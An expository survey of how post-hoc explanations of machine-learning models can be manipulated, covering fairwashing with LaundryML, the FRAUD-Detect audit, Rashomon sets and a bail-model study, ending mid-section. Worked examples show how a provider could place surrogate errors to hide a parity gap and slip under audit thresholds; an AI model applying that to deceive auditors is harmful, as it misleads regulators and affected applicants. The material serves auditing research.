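# How post-hoc explanations of machine-learning models can be manipulated

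## What a post-hoc explanation is and why many fit equally well

A post-hoc explanation is an account, produced by a separate method after training, of how a machine-learning model behaves. The model is a function fitted to past data that takes the features of a case (such as a person's income, debts and age) and returns a prediction. Many of the most accurate models combine these features in ways nobody can follow by inspection, and companies keep many simpler models secret. Both kinds are black boxes, meaning that people can see their predictions but can't see or understand how they work. Post-hoc explanations are attractive because the owner doesn't have to simplify the model or hand it over.

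When a bank in the United States scores loan applications with a black-box model and refuses an applicant, it must send her a notice with the "principal reasons" for the refusal. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes proposals to generate such notices with explanation methods, meaning algorithms such as the ones below. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) names the parties in this exchange. The creator builds the system and uses it to make decisions, the decision subject is the applicant, the explanation provider gives the reasons, and the explanation recipient receives them. An outside examiner, or auditor, may check the model or its explanation on the applicant's behalf.

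In the loan case, most of the problems arise because the bank both creates the model and provides the explanation. The applicant may want to contest the refusal, and the bank would prefer that she have no grounds to do so. Bordt and colleagues call this an adversarial context. In a cooperative context, such as when engineers debug their own model, everyone wants the most informative explanation available.

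### Fidelity, the usual yardstick

Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish post-hoc explanations from intrinsic ones, where the model is readable enough to be its own explanation, as a short decision tree is. They also distinguish global explanations, which describe the whole model, from local ones, which describe one decision. The bank might show a regulator a global explanation of how it lends and send the refused applicant a local one. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, write that global explanations help people validate a model before it goes into service, while local ones help people review individual decisions.

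The standard measure of quality is fidelity. For a black box $B$ and an explanation $E$ that itself makes predictions, Lakkaraju and Bastani define it as

$$\text{fidelity}(E) = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[\ell(E(x), B(x))\big],$$

where $p$ is the distribution of real cases and $\ell$ can be 1 when the two predictions differ and 0 when they agree. Fidelity is then the share of cases on which explanation and model agree. An explanation that gives the bank's own answer for 9,500 of 10,000 applicants has a fidelity of 95%.

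The average covers only real applicants, so it ignores behaviour on inputs that no applicant has. The formula also compares only outputs, not which features the model and the explanation use. Some explanations are just lists of numbers, so they make no predictions to compare. For local explanations, Yang and colleagues report that researchers commonly alter the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and check whether the prediction changes.

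### Four kinds of explanation

A surrogate is a small, readable model, such as a decision tree or a list of if-then rules, that imitates the black box. The bank runs past applications through its black box, records the decisions, and fits the rules to those decisions rather than to whether the applicants repaid. The rule list then serves as a global explanation.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, does something similar around a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start from the case $x$, generate many altered versions $z$ of it, ask the black box $f$ for its prediction on each, and fit a simple model $g$ to the results, with nearby versions weighing more. The explanation is the $g$ that minimises

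$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big).$$

The sum is a weighted squared error. Here $z'$ is a simplified description of $z$ (for instance, which words a text contains), $D$ is a distance, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The penalty $\Omega$ keeps $g$ readable; in the original version, it rules out any linear model with more than $K$ features. The coefficients of $g$ form a feature attribution, a set of numbers that give each feature's contribution to the prediction.

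Post-hoc explanations can work very well when the people producing them aren't trying to mislead. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts, and found that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a coincidental pattern in the dataset, which could not be detected from its accuracy alone.

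The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the explanation method SHAP on it, with features as players. Let $N$ be the set of $d$ features, and let $v(S)$ be the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. Feature $i$ receives

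$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The bracket is the change in the prediction when feature $i$ becomes known after the features in $S$, and weighting by the fraction averages this change over every order in which the features could become known. The attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, usually the average prediction over some sample of cases. Suppose the bank's score rises by 2 points per thousand of income and falls by 3 per missed payment. An applicant who earns 30,000 against an average of 40,000, and has missed four payments against an average of one, gets −20 for income and −9 for missed payments. These add up to −29, the difference between her score and the average.

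Lundberg and Lee also prove that, among explanations that add up feature by feature, only the Shapley value satisfies the summing rule and two other reasonable requirements. This theorem gives SHAP much of its authority, but it holds for a given $v$, which someone has to choose.

The input gradient is the vector of derivatives $\partial f/\partial x_i$ at the case being explained. It measures how fast the output changes as each feature moves a tiny amount. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), a paper on image classifiers, popularized it as the "saliency map", a picture of which pixels the class score is most sensitive to. Computing one takes a single backward pass through the network. The gradient describes the function only very close to the case being explained. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that a feature can change a prediction substantially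 and still have a gradient near zero if the function happens to be flat at that point.

A counterfactual explanation is a changed input that would have received a different decision, such as the same application with an income 10,000 euros higher.

### Features that stand in for each other

Suppose that two features in the bank's records, $x_1$ and $x_2$, always have equal values, and that the bank approves everyone with $x_2 \geq 0$. Suppose also that a lender may properly consider $x_1$ but not $x_2$. An applicant with $x_1 = x_2 = -1.2$ scores −1.2, so the bank refuses her.

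We can try to explain the score with the formula $a x_1 + (1-a) x_2$. With $a = 0.5$ she gets −0.6 − 0.6 = −1.2. With $a = 1$ the formula is just $x_1$, which also gives −1.2. Every value of $a$ gives the model's score for every applicant, because the two features are equal and the weights sum to one. All these explanations have perfect fidelity, but the one with $a = 1$ omits the only feature the model uses. With $a = 2$ the formula is $2x_1 - x_2$, and a reader would conclude that a high $x_2$ counts against an applicant, when it actually counts in their favor.

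Lakkaraju and Bastani formalize this in their Theorem 3.1. In their proof, $x_1$ follows a standard normal distribution, $x_2$ equals $x_1$, the black box tests whether $x_2 \geq 0$, and the explanation tests whether $x_1 \geq 0$. The explanation always agrees with the black box, but it shows $x_1$, the feature people want to see, and omits $x_2$, the one they would object to. They call such an explanation potentially misleading because they assume, and later test with users, that people decide whether to trust a model mostly by which features appear in the explanation.

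The theorem is an existence claim about a constructed case, and real features seldom match exactly, so Theorem 3.2 allows for approximate matches. Suppose the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the black box on 5% of cases, another model without the prohibited features disagrees with the black box on 3%, and explaining this substitute in acceptable terms adds one percentage point of error. Theorem 3.2 adds these figures, counting the 3% twice, to get 5 + 6 + 1 = 12%. If the audience tolerates an error of 12% or more, an explanation exists that leaves out the prohibited features and still passes. The proof only chains disagreements together, but it makes the risk measurable. The risk depends on how well the permitted features can reconstruct the prohibited ones, and in records about people they often can to some degree.

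An application with $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = -1$ would distinguish the rival formulas, because the model refuses it and the explanation "$x_1 \geq 0$" predicts an approval. But no such applicant exists, because all real cases lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$. This line is the example's data manifold, the region of input space where real cases lie. Inputs elsewhere are off-manifold. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) starts from the common assumption that real data occupy a region of far lower dimension than the space around it. Training determines the model's behaviour along that region. In the other directions, which are the large majority, the model's behaviour is more or less an accident of training, or a free choice for whoever trains it.

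An explanation that names the wrong feature can cause harm even if each real applicant gets the same decision under either formula. The decisions match as long as the two features stay equal, but if a refused applicant trusts the explanation and raises $x_1$ while $x_2$ stays the same, the lender will still refuse them. And where a law forbids lenders to use $x_2$, a lender can't defend using it by showing that another feature would have given the same results.

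### Room to disagree

An explanation short enough to read rarely has perfect fidelity, so whoever builds it has some choice about where the errors fall. Suppose the bank's 10,000 applicants fall into two groups of 5,000, and the model approves 60% of one group and 40% of the other. The parity gap, the difference between the groups' rates of favourable decisions, is 20 points. A surrogate with 95% fidelity may differ from the model on 500 applicants. If these disagreements fall at random, the surrogate's parity gap is still about 18 points. If the surrogate instead approves 500 members of the disadvantaged group whom the model refused, and matches the model everywhere else, the gap is 10 points. At 90% fidelity, it can approve 1,000 such applicants, which reduces the gap to zero.

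This is the arithmetic behind fairwashing, the use of an explanation to give a false impression that a model is fair. The figures are an upper limit, because a short rule list can place its errors on a particular group of 500 people only if some simple rule picks them out. Experiments are needed to show how close a provider can get to that limit.

The general name for this kind of freedom is the Rashomon set. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, take the term from Kurosawa's film, in which four witnesses give different accounts of one encounter. In the form that *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) uses, it is the set of all models in a class $\mathcal{F}$ whose loss is within a margin $\epsilon$ of the best model's:

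$$R(\epsilon) = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : \text{Loss}(f) \leq \text{Loss}(f^*) + \epsilon\}.$$

A bank can choose which model to deploy from many that predict repayment about equally well. It can then choose which surrogate model to show as the explanation, because many surrogates imitate the deployed model about equally well.

Fisher and colleagues measure how far the members differ by scrambling one feature and dividing the new loss by the old, which gives a model's reliance on that feature. If we add noise to the earlier example of equal features, we can have the best possible model err on 10% of applicants and a coin toss on 50%. For a model that uses only $x_2$, scrambling $x_2$ raises the error from 10% to 50%, a reliance of 5. A model that uses only $x_1$ is equally accurate but has a reliance on $x_2$ of 1, which means it doesn't use $x_2$ at all. Fisher and colleagues would report the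 whole range instead of picking one model from it. They did this for COMPAS, a proprietary score of the risk that a defendant will reoffend, which they could not inspect, and concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies were probably not the dominant factors in it. This conclusion assumes that some accurate model in their class relies on those features as much as COMPAS does. Still, it is a good use of multiplicity, because the range is determined by the prediction problem and not by an analyst's choice.

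### Mattered compared with what?

Even when a model is fully known, we can't say which feature mattered without choosing a comparison. Suppose a loan requires both a job and a guarantor, so that $f = x_1 x_2$, and the applicant has both. If we compare the applicant with someone who has neither, the Shapley value gives each feature half the credit. If we compare them with someone who has a job but no guarantor, the guarantor gets all of it. Both answers are correct because each is relative to a different comparison. Sarpong and Commey use the same function to show that explanations can disagree without any of them being wrong.

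The comparison also determines what it means for a feature to be "unknown". In the example with equal features, half of all applicants get a loan, so a refused applicant is 0.5 below the average and SHAP must distribute −0.5. Lundberg and Lee define $v$ through conditional expectations. Knowing $x_1$ then reveals $x_2$, so each feature gets −0.25. In practice they often treat the features as independent, which pairs the applicant's $x_1$ with other people's $x_2$. Then $x_1$ gets 0 and $x_2$ gets the full −0.5. This simplified version finds the feature the model uses, but it does so by querying the model off the data manifold, where a provider can change the model's behaviour without reducing its accuracy.

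Tests of explanations have the same problem. Suppose the bank refuses anyone with low income and high debt, and also anyone with a short job history and a missed payment, and the applicant has all four. One explanation names low income and high debt. These are enough for a refusal, but she would still be refused without them because of the other pair. Another explanation names low income and the short job history. These alone would not cause a refusal, but without them she would get the loan. The first explanation scores higher on a measure called sufficiency, which keeps only the named features, and the second scores higher on one called comprehensiveness, which deletes them. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two measures, and a third, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that an explanation must be faithful to the model but that faithfulness is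 not enough, and that whoever picks a measure should justify it based on the setting. Bordt and colleagues go further and argue that a complicated model's decision generally has no unique true reason, even for an expert who can see everything.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) compares the set of functions that match the model's prediction for the applicant with the narrower set that match both the prediction and the explanation. An explanation counts as informative if, with positive probability, the narrower set allows fewer patterns of decisions on a random sample of other cases. If the recipient knows only that the model is a decision tree, SHAP is uninformative because it rules out no pattern of decisions for other applicants. Gradients and counterfactuals are also uninformative if she knows only that the model is a differentiable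 function. All these methods become informative once she knows that the function is simple, for instance that the tree is shallow or that the output cannot change quickly as the input changes.

Most trained models are probably less extreme than the worst case in their class, so the result is less worrying for an engineer who knows how the training went. A refused applicant doesn't know this and has to rely on what the bank says. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a related "identifiability barrier" for every method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs, and treats fairwashing more as a consequence of that barrier than as a special attack. This seems right for models that compute the same function in different ways internally. The equal-features case is less serious, because an auditor who can submit any input can expose the difference with one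 query.

### Accidents, disagreements and manipulation

Explanations can differ without anyone intending it. LIME draws its altered cases at random, so two runs on the same applicant can give different coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the method fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists the sampling among several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Retraining the model has a similar effect. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares equally good networks that differ only in chance elements of their training, and finds that the random starting weights usually change the attribution maps most, while the order of the data matters less. Drawing more samples reduces the part of this instability that comes from LIME, and repeated runs at least show how large it is.

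Explanation methods can disagree even without randomness. SHAP and the input gradient can rank features differently for the same model and the same applicant because they measure different things, so more computation will not remove the disagreement.

A provider manipulates an explanation deliberately. Bordt and colleagues list what a provider controls: the explanation method, its parameters, the exact shape of the model's decision boundary and, for some methods, the reference data, which is the sample of cases used for comparison. Some manipulation goes beyond selecting an explanation and alters what is being explained. Anders and colleagues distinguish attacks that slightly change the input from their own, which changes the model and leaves the input alone.

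Instability, disagreement and manipulation call for different checks. Running the same method again can reveal instability, and running a second method can reveal disagreement. Neither check necessarily reveals manipulation, because a manipulated explanation can be stable and a provider can report its method and settings truthfully. Suppose a bank runs LIME with twenty random seeds and sends the applicant the result most flattering to itself. The bank has computed that result correctly, so an auditor who reruns LIME with the same seed will get the same numbers.

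## A fair-looking rule list for an unfair classifier, and a test that detects it

A provider can hide a parity gap in a surrogate's errors only if some short set of rules mispredicts the model's decisions for the people who account for the gap. In *Fairwashing*, a term they coined, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) present a program that searches for such rules. They imagine a company facing a "suing group" of people who think its model treated them unfairly and ask how it reached its decisions. They read European data protection law as requiring the company to give these people an explanation but not defining what counts as a valid one, so the company can answer with whichever surrogate suits it.

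### How LaundryML searches

The program, LaundryML, produces rule lists, which are chains of if-then rules with a default at the end. The first rule that applies to a person determines the prediction. For example, a rule list might predict a high income for anyone with large capital gains, a high income for anyone else who has a degree and is over 40, and a low income for everyone else.

LaundryML builds on CORELS, an algorithm that finds the rule list with the lowest sum of error rate and a penalty for length. There are far too many lists to try them all. CORELS builds lists up rule by rule and drops a whole branch once it can prove that no list in it will beat the best one so far. LaundryML uses the black box's decisions as the correct answers, as any surrogate does, and adds a term for unfairness. It looks for the list $c$ that minimises

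$$(1-\beta)\,\text{misc}(c) + \beta\,\text{unfairness}(c) + \lambda K,$$

where misc is the share of people on whom the list and the black box disagree, unfairness is the size of the list's parity gap, and $K$ is the number of rules. The provider sets $\beta$, between 0 and 1, according to how much it cares about looking fair.

Suppose two lists are equally long. A faithful list disagrees with the black box on 5% of people and has a gap of 18 points, while a fair-looking list disagrees on 10% and has no gap. Lower scores are better. With $\beta = 0.2$, the faithful list scores 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.076 and the fair-looking list scores 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.080, so the faithful list ranks first. With $\beta = 0.5$, the scores are 0.115 and 0.050, so the fair-looking list ranks first.

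The list with the lowest score may still contain an embarrassing rule, so LaundryML returns many lists. After finding the lowest-scoring list, it forbids one of that list's conditions and searches again, then repeats this for each of the other conditions. It puts the resulting lists in a queue, takes out the lowest-scoring one, and repeats the process on that list. The provider can then read through the lists and pick one.

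### Results on income and reoffending

Aïvodji and colleagues tried this on two datasets. Adult Income holds records of 32,561 people from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. ProPublica Recidivism holds records of 6,167 offenders in Florida, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. Later papers call the second dataset COMPAS, after the risk score described in the previous section.

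For each dataset, they trained a random forest (a large collection of decision trees that vote) on one part of the data. The people in a separate part served as the suing group, and the rule lists had to explain the forest's decisions about them. They ran LaundryML with twelve combinations of $\beta$ and $\lambda$ and took 50 lists from each run. They discarded every list whose parity gap was more than half the forest's and chose the most faithful of the rest.

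On Adult Income, the gap between men and women was 0.13 for the forest and 0.058 for the chosen list, which had a fidelity of 0.908. On the recidivism data, where the groups were defendants of different races, the gap was 0.17 for the model and 0.080 for the list, but the list's fidelity was only 0.748. This list is a poor explanation because it contradicts the model in about a quarter of cases, and an auditor who required 90% fidelity would reject it.

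The sensitive attribute also seemed to matter less in the rule list. FairML, an auditing tool that ranks features by their influence on a model's predictions, ranked sex second for the income forest and last for the rule list. On the recidivism data, race fell from fifth to thirteenth. An auditor who ran FairML on the forest would see the higher ranks, so this part of the deception works only on people who can examine only the surrogate.

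Aïvodji and colleagues also studied individual complaints. They selected 2,634 women and 285 black defendants who had received unfavourable predictions and whose neighbourhoods (the most similar 10% of the suing group) showed a parity gap above 0.05. For each person they looked for a list that matched the forest's prediction for that person and had the smallest possible gap among the neighbours. With $\beta = 0.1$ they found a matching list for 92.9% of the women and all of the defendants. With $\beta = 0.9$ they found one for everyone; the women's lists had no gap, and the defendants' lists had at most half the forest's gap.

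These local results are weaker evidence than the global ones. Under the paper's definition, a local list has perfect fidelity if it agrees with the forest about the one person who complained. A list that has no rules and predicts a low income for everybody meets this standard for every woman the forest predicts to have a low income, and its parity gap is zero.

### The trick on 1,000 applicants

To see where the errors go, we can shrink the bank from the previous section to 1,000 applicants, 500 in group A and 500 in group B. The model approves 300 people in A (60%) and 200 in B (40%), a gap of 20 points. If a surrogate changes 50 of the 300 refusals in B to approvals, it halves the gap at 95% fidelity, as before. If it changes 100, it removes the gap at 90% fidelity.

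The rule list can close the gap with little loss of fidelity because all its errors shift the gap in the same direction. Each percentage point of fidelity the provider gives up removes two points of the gap. The loss is even smaller when the disadvantaged group is small. If group B had only 100 of the 1,000 applicants, with the same approval rates, changing 20 decisions would close the whole gap and leave a fidelity of 98%.

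A small gap also takes fewer changes to hide than a large one. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) similarly concludes, for audits of language models, that a model is easier to fairwash the closer it is to being fair. This limits the harm somewhat, because smaller gaps matter less.

### New datasets, new people and new models

Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, repeated the attack on four datasets. They kept the earlier two and added a Portuguese bank's marketing calls (Marketing) and the payment records of credit card users in Taiwan (Default Credit). They trained four types of black box on each dataset, explained them with logistic regressions, rule lists and decision trees, and measured unfairness in four ways. They set 300 different ceilings on unfairness and looked for the most faithful surrogate below each one, instead of combining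 fidelity and unfairness in one score. This gives the whole trade-off between the two.

Logistic regressions with less than half the black box's unfairness still had fidelity above 92% on Adult Income, 96% on Marketing, 81% on COMPAS and 90% on Default Credit. Surrogates with no ceiling on unfairness were only slightly more faithful. The Default Credit result means little, because the black boxes there had parity gaps of only 2 or 3 points. On COMPAS, where the gaps were 24 to 28 points and there was far more unfairness to hide, the surrogates were the least faithful.

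A company fits a fairwashed surrogate to the suing group's data, but testing the surrogate on other people does not reliably expose it. In the 2019 experiments, fidelity dropped slightly on new people. The 2021 study tested this systematically and found nearly the same trade-off on new people as on the suing group, with a large drop in fidelity in only a fraction of cases. Fairwashing a surrogate is the same optimisation problem as training a fair model, except that the black box's decisions replace the true outcomes, so a dishonest company can use the methods researchers have developed to keep fair models fair on new data.

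Updating the model doesn't reliably expose the surrogate either. On Adult Income, a fairwashed logistic regression agreed with the neural network it was meant to explain on 95% of people, and with three other types of black box on 93% to 95%. All four black boxes had learned from the same data with almost the same accuracy and probably agreed on most people, so the similar results are not very surprising. Fairwashing did not transfer in some other combinations of models. Still, a company that often retrains its model could keep using an old fairwashed explanation.

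Because fidelity reveals so little, Aïvodji and colleagues propose to measure the risk directly. They take the Rashomon set, which is all surrogates of a given type that reach a stated fidelity, and compute the lowest unfairness in it. If even the fairest surrogate is about as unfair as the black box, a dishonest provider has no fairer-looking one to present. The risk is high if the lowest unfairness is close to zero. For logistic regressions, the range of unfairness was wider on Adult Income than on COMPAS, consistent with the attacks' greater success on Adult Income. An auditor can use this measure before seeing any explanation, but it shows only the opportunity for fairwashing, since a company with a wide range to choose from may still hand over an honest surrogate.

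### Comparing errors group by group

The 2021 paper ends by suggesting that a fairwashed surrogate might be less faithful on particular subgroups. Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, including two of the earlier authors, turned this idea into a test called FRAUD-Detect in *Washing The Unwashable* (2022). The auditor needs the suing group's data, the decisions these people received, their group membership, and a way to run the surrogate on that data. The auditor doesn't need access to the black box because the complainants supply its decisions.

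For each group $a$, the auditor computes two rates. $T_a$ is the share of the model's approvals that the surrogate also approves, and $F_a$ is the share of the model's refusals that the surrogate approves by mistake. With their complements, these make a list of four numbers per group. The test compares the two lists with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

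$$C_a = [\,T_a,\; F_a,\; 1-F_a,\; 1-T_a\,], \qquad C_{KL} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} C_{0,i}\,\ln\frac{C_{0,i}}{C_{1,i}}.$$

The divergence is zero if the surrogate makes each type of error at the same rate in both groups. If the divergence exceeds a threshold, the auditor concludes that the provider has fairwashed the surrogate.

In the example, the surrogate with 50 changed decisions wrongly approves 50 of the 300 people the model refused in group B and none of the 200 it refused in group A. The table compares this surrogate with three others, taking group A first in the formula.

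| Surrogate | Fidelity | Parity gap | False approvals in A | False approvals in B | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errs on 5% of approvals and refusals in both groups | 95% | 18 points | 10 of 200 | 15 of 300 | 0 |
| Approves 50 refused people in B | 95% | 10 points | 0 of 200 | 50 of 300 | 0.18 |
| Approves 100 refused people in B | 90% | 0 points | 0 of 200 | 100 of 300 | 0.41 |
| Errs on 25% of approvals and refusals in both groups | 75% | 10 points | 50 of 200 | 75 of 300 | 0 |

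Two surrogates in the table have the same 95% fidelity, and only the divergence distinguishes the one with even errors from the one with targeted errors. Making the errors perfectly even would evade the test, but the last row shows that, in this example, a surrogate with equal error rates can halve the gap only by losing a quarter of its fidelity.

The divergence depends on the order of the groups. If we take group B first, it is infinite for both manipulated surrogates, because the formula divides by group A's false-approval rate, which is zero. Real data seldom produce an exact zero, but some heavily fairwashed runs on Adult Income did. An auditor should therefore choose the order and a way of handling zeros before looking at the results.

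An auditor who has all this information can find that the model is unfair by this measure without FRAUD-Detect, by comparing the model's own approval rates for each group (60% and 40% in the example). FRAUD-Detect is useful for showing that the explanation is dishonest, which matters if the company offers the surrogate as proof that its decisions rest on legitimate grounds.

### Honest surrogates understate the gap too

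It might seem enough to compare the surrogate's parity gap with the model's and call any difference fairwashing. Shamsabadi and colleagues reject this because an honest surrogate can differ as well. Suppose a surrogate has the same rates $T$ and $F$ in both groups, and the model approves a share $\mu_a$ of group $a$. The surrogate then approves the share

$$\mu_a T + (1-\mu_a) F.$$

If we subtract one group's share from the other's, we get

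$$\text{gap of surrogate} = \text{gap of model} \times (T - F).$$

Unless the surrogate copies every decision correctly, $T - F$ is less than 1, so the surrogate shows a smaller gap than the model has. In the first row of the table, $T - F$ is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, so a 20-point gap in the model appears as 18 points in the surrogate, even without manipulation.

Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude from this that fairwashing cannot be completely eliminated when the model is unfair. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) repeats this conclusion. The general claim is slightly too strong, because the formula assumes equal error rates. Suppose a surrogate wrongly approves 25 people and wrongly refuses 25 people in each group. The errors cancel out, so the surrogate shows the correct gap of 20 points with a fidelity of 90%. Its error rates differ a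 little between the groups, but its divergence is only 0.02. An auditor could reasonably ask a company for a surrogate whose gap matches the model's, as this one does.

The formula also helps us judge the 2019 results. An honest surrogate that errs on a quarter of approvals and a quarter of refusals has $T - F = 0.5$, so on the recidivism data it would show a gap of 0.17 × 0.5 = 0.085. LaundryML's list had almost the same fidelity and a gap of 0.080, so most of the reduction may have come from inaccuracy alone. On Adult Income, the same calculation for a surrogate with 9.2% errors gives 0.13 × 0.816 = 0.106. The list's gap was only 0.058, which suggests that the search selected errors that reduced the gap. These comparisons are rough because real errors may not be spread evenly across approvals and refusals.

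### Where to set the threshold

Shamsabadi and colleagues tested FRAUD-Detect on COMPAS, Adult Income and Bank Marketing. They used four types of black box, with decision trees and logistic regressions as surrogates. The divergence rose as they forced the surrogate's gap down. For decision trees that explained a random forest on COMPAS, halving the gap quadrupled the divergence.

They then considered a provider who knows about the test and looks for the surrogate with the smallest gap among those that are faithful enough and stay below the threshold. One of the black boxes on COMPAS was AdaBoost, a weighted vote of many simple classifiers, with a parity gap of 0.214. With a threshold of 0.2, the provider could pass the test with a logistic regression that had no gap. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest achievable gap was 0.107. They call their test robust because of results like this one,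 but hiding half of the gap may be enough for a company.

The 1,000 applicants show how a provider can do this. At 90% fidelity, it has 100 errors to distribute. Suppose that in group A its surrogate wrongly refuses 35 people and wrongly approves 10, while in group B it wrongly refuses 15 and wrongly approves 40. The surrogate then approves 275 people in A and 225 in B, a gap of 10 points. An unmanipulated surrogate with 100 evenly spread errors would have a gap of 16 points. The manipulated surrogate's divergence is only about 0.05, because errors of both types in both groups keep the rates similar.

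A lower threshold would catch more manipulation, but it would also flag more surrogates that hide almost nothing. For AdaBoost and logistic regression on COMPAS, the average divergence was 0.10 at the level labelled 5% fairwashing and 0.16 at 50%, with considerable variation between runs. A threshold of 0.1 might therefore flag about half of the very mild cases, while a threshold of 0.2 would miss many of the serious ones. On Bank Marketing the two averages were 0.033 and 0.036, too close for any threshold to separate the two levels. A positive result seems more useful as a reason to investigate than as proof of dishonesty.

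Low approval rates may be part of the problem on Bank Marketing, where few customers accepted the bank's offer. Suppose a model approves 14% of group A (70 of 500 people) and 6% of group B (30 of 500). A surrogate that wrongly refuses half of the approved people in each group approves 7% and 3%. The gap falls from 8 points to 4, but fidelity is still 95%, and the error rates are identical in both groups, so the divergence is zero. An auditor who used the ratio of approval rates instead of the gap would see no improvement, because group B's rate is three sevenths of group A's in both the model and the surrogate.

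### Hiding the attribute without any errors

If a surrogate copies every decision, there are no errors to compare. Wilhelm and Zweig (2024), in *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI*, show that a provider can still make such a surrogate look less discriminatory by changing the order in which it checks its conditions. In their example, a bank lends only to elves who earn more than 10 coins a month, and never to ogres. A decision tree for this policy can check species first and then salary, or the reverse. Both trees give the same decisions, but Wilhelm and Zweig assume people will find the one that starts with species more discriminatory. The order matters even more if a regulator limits the depth of the tree to keep it readable.

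A common tree-building algorithm chooses the order of questions by Gini impurity, the chance that two cases drawn at random (with replacement) from a set received different decisions. For each possible question, the algorithm computes the average impurity of the resulting branches, weighted by their size, and it puts the question with the lowest average first. Suppose there are ten creatures, six elves and four ogres, and half of each species has a high salary. The average is 0.24 for salary and 0.30 for species, so the tree starts with salary. With four elves and six ogres, the averages are 0.24 for salary and 0.20 for species, so the tree starts with species. The first question therefore depends on the sample, even though the bank's policy is the same.

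Wilhelm and Zweig prove a general rule for policies like this one, where an applicant needs a favourable value on every feature. If the features are independent, the tree starts with the feature that has a favourable value in the fewest sample cases. A bank that chooses the sample can therefore move the species question to the bottom of the tree by including many elves.

A regulator who supplies the sample can prevent this, but some discrimination will still be below the tree's top question. Suppose half the creatures are ogres. The bank refuses everyone with a low salary, approves everyone with a high salary, and approves only elves among those with a medium salary. Even if half the creatures have a medium salary and a quarter are at each of the other two levels, the tree starts with a question about salary, because the impurity is 0.33 after the best salary question and 0.375 after the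 species question.

FRAUD-Detect gives a divergence of zero for all these trees if they are complete, but it can detect a tree that stops before the species question. In the sample with six elves, a tree with only the salary question approves the two well-paid ogres, whom the bank refused, and makes no such mistake about any elf. Wilhelm and Zweig point to a simpler check for the policy that refuses every ogre, counting the approvals of each species.

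### What the auditor has to know

FRAUD-Detect depends on knowing each person's group, which complainants or companies may not have on record. One option is to infer it. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023, later revised), Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues inferred gender from names with 94.2% accuracy. They used this in a different kind of audit, which compares a company's answers to an auditor with what its users see. On Adult Income, they detected manipulation 70% of the time with 127 comparisons.

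FRAUD-Detect would probably still work if errors of this size were random. Suppose the auditor assigns 6% of the 1,000 applicants to the wrong group. For the surrogate with 50 changed decisions, the measured false-approval rates would be about 16% in group B and 1.5% in group A, compared with the true 17% and 0%. Errors that depend on the decisions could distort these rates more, so a company should have no influence over how the auditor infers the groups.

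A harder problem is that the company can calculate its own score in advance. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proves that a company that knows exactly what an auditor will accept as honest can always give answers that look both fair and honest, if such answers exist. The paper argues that this applies to FRAUD-Detect, because the auditor's standard comes from the company's own model. It suggests that auditors collect a private set of cases with known correct outcomes and check how often the company's answers contradict those outcomes.

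In their simulated audits, which check decisions directly without surrogates, companies could still hide 10 to 20 points of unfairness. Auditing more cases reduced the hidden unfairness to zero for an easy task, recognising whether someone in a photograph is smiling. For the harder tasks, some unfairness stayed hidden even with 5,000 cases, because honest companies' models also make many mistakes on these tasks, which the auditor has to tolerate.

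FRAUD-Detect also works only for global surrogates. A refused applicant who receives a local explanation has only one decision to compare, so she can't calculate error rates for two groups. For feature attributions, *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes a separate check called AXE, which scores each explanation by the accuracy of a small nearest-neighbour model fitted for it. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) reports that, in a replication of one known attack, AXE always scored the correct attribution above the manipulated ones.

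## Law students shown three explanations of one bail model

The LaundryML experiments measured how fair a surrogate could look but did not test whether anyone would believe it. To study that kind of trust, Lakkaraju and Bastani built a bail model that law students would object to, generated three explanations that matched it almost equally well, and asked the students whether they would trust the model.

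### The model and its explanations

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant goes free on bail or waits in jail for trial. The dataset covers about 32,000 defendants whom state courts released on bail between 1990 and 2009, with 37 features for each, including criminal record and marital status. It labels defendants "risky" if they then fled or committed a new crime.

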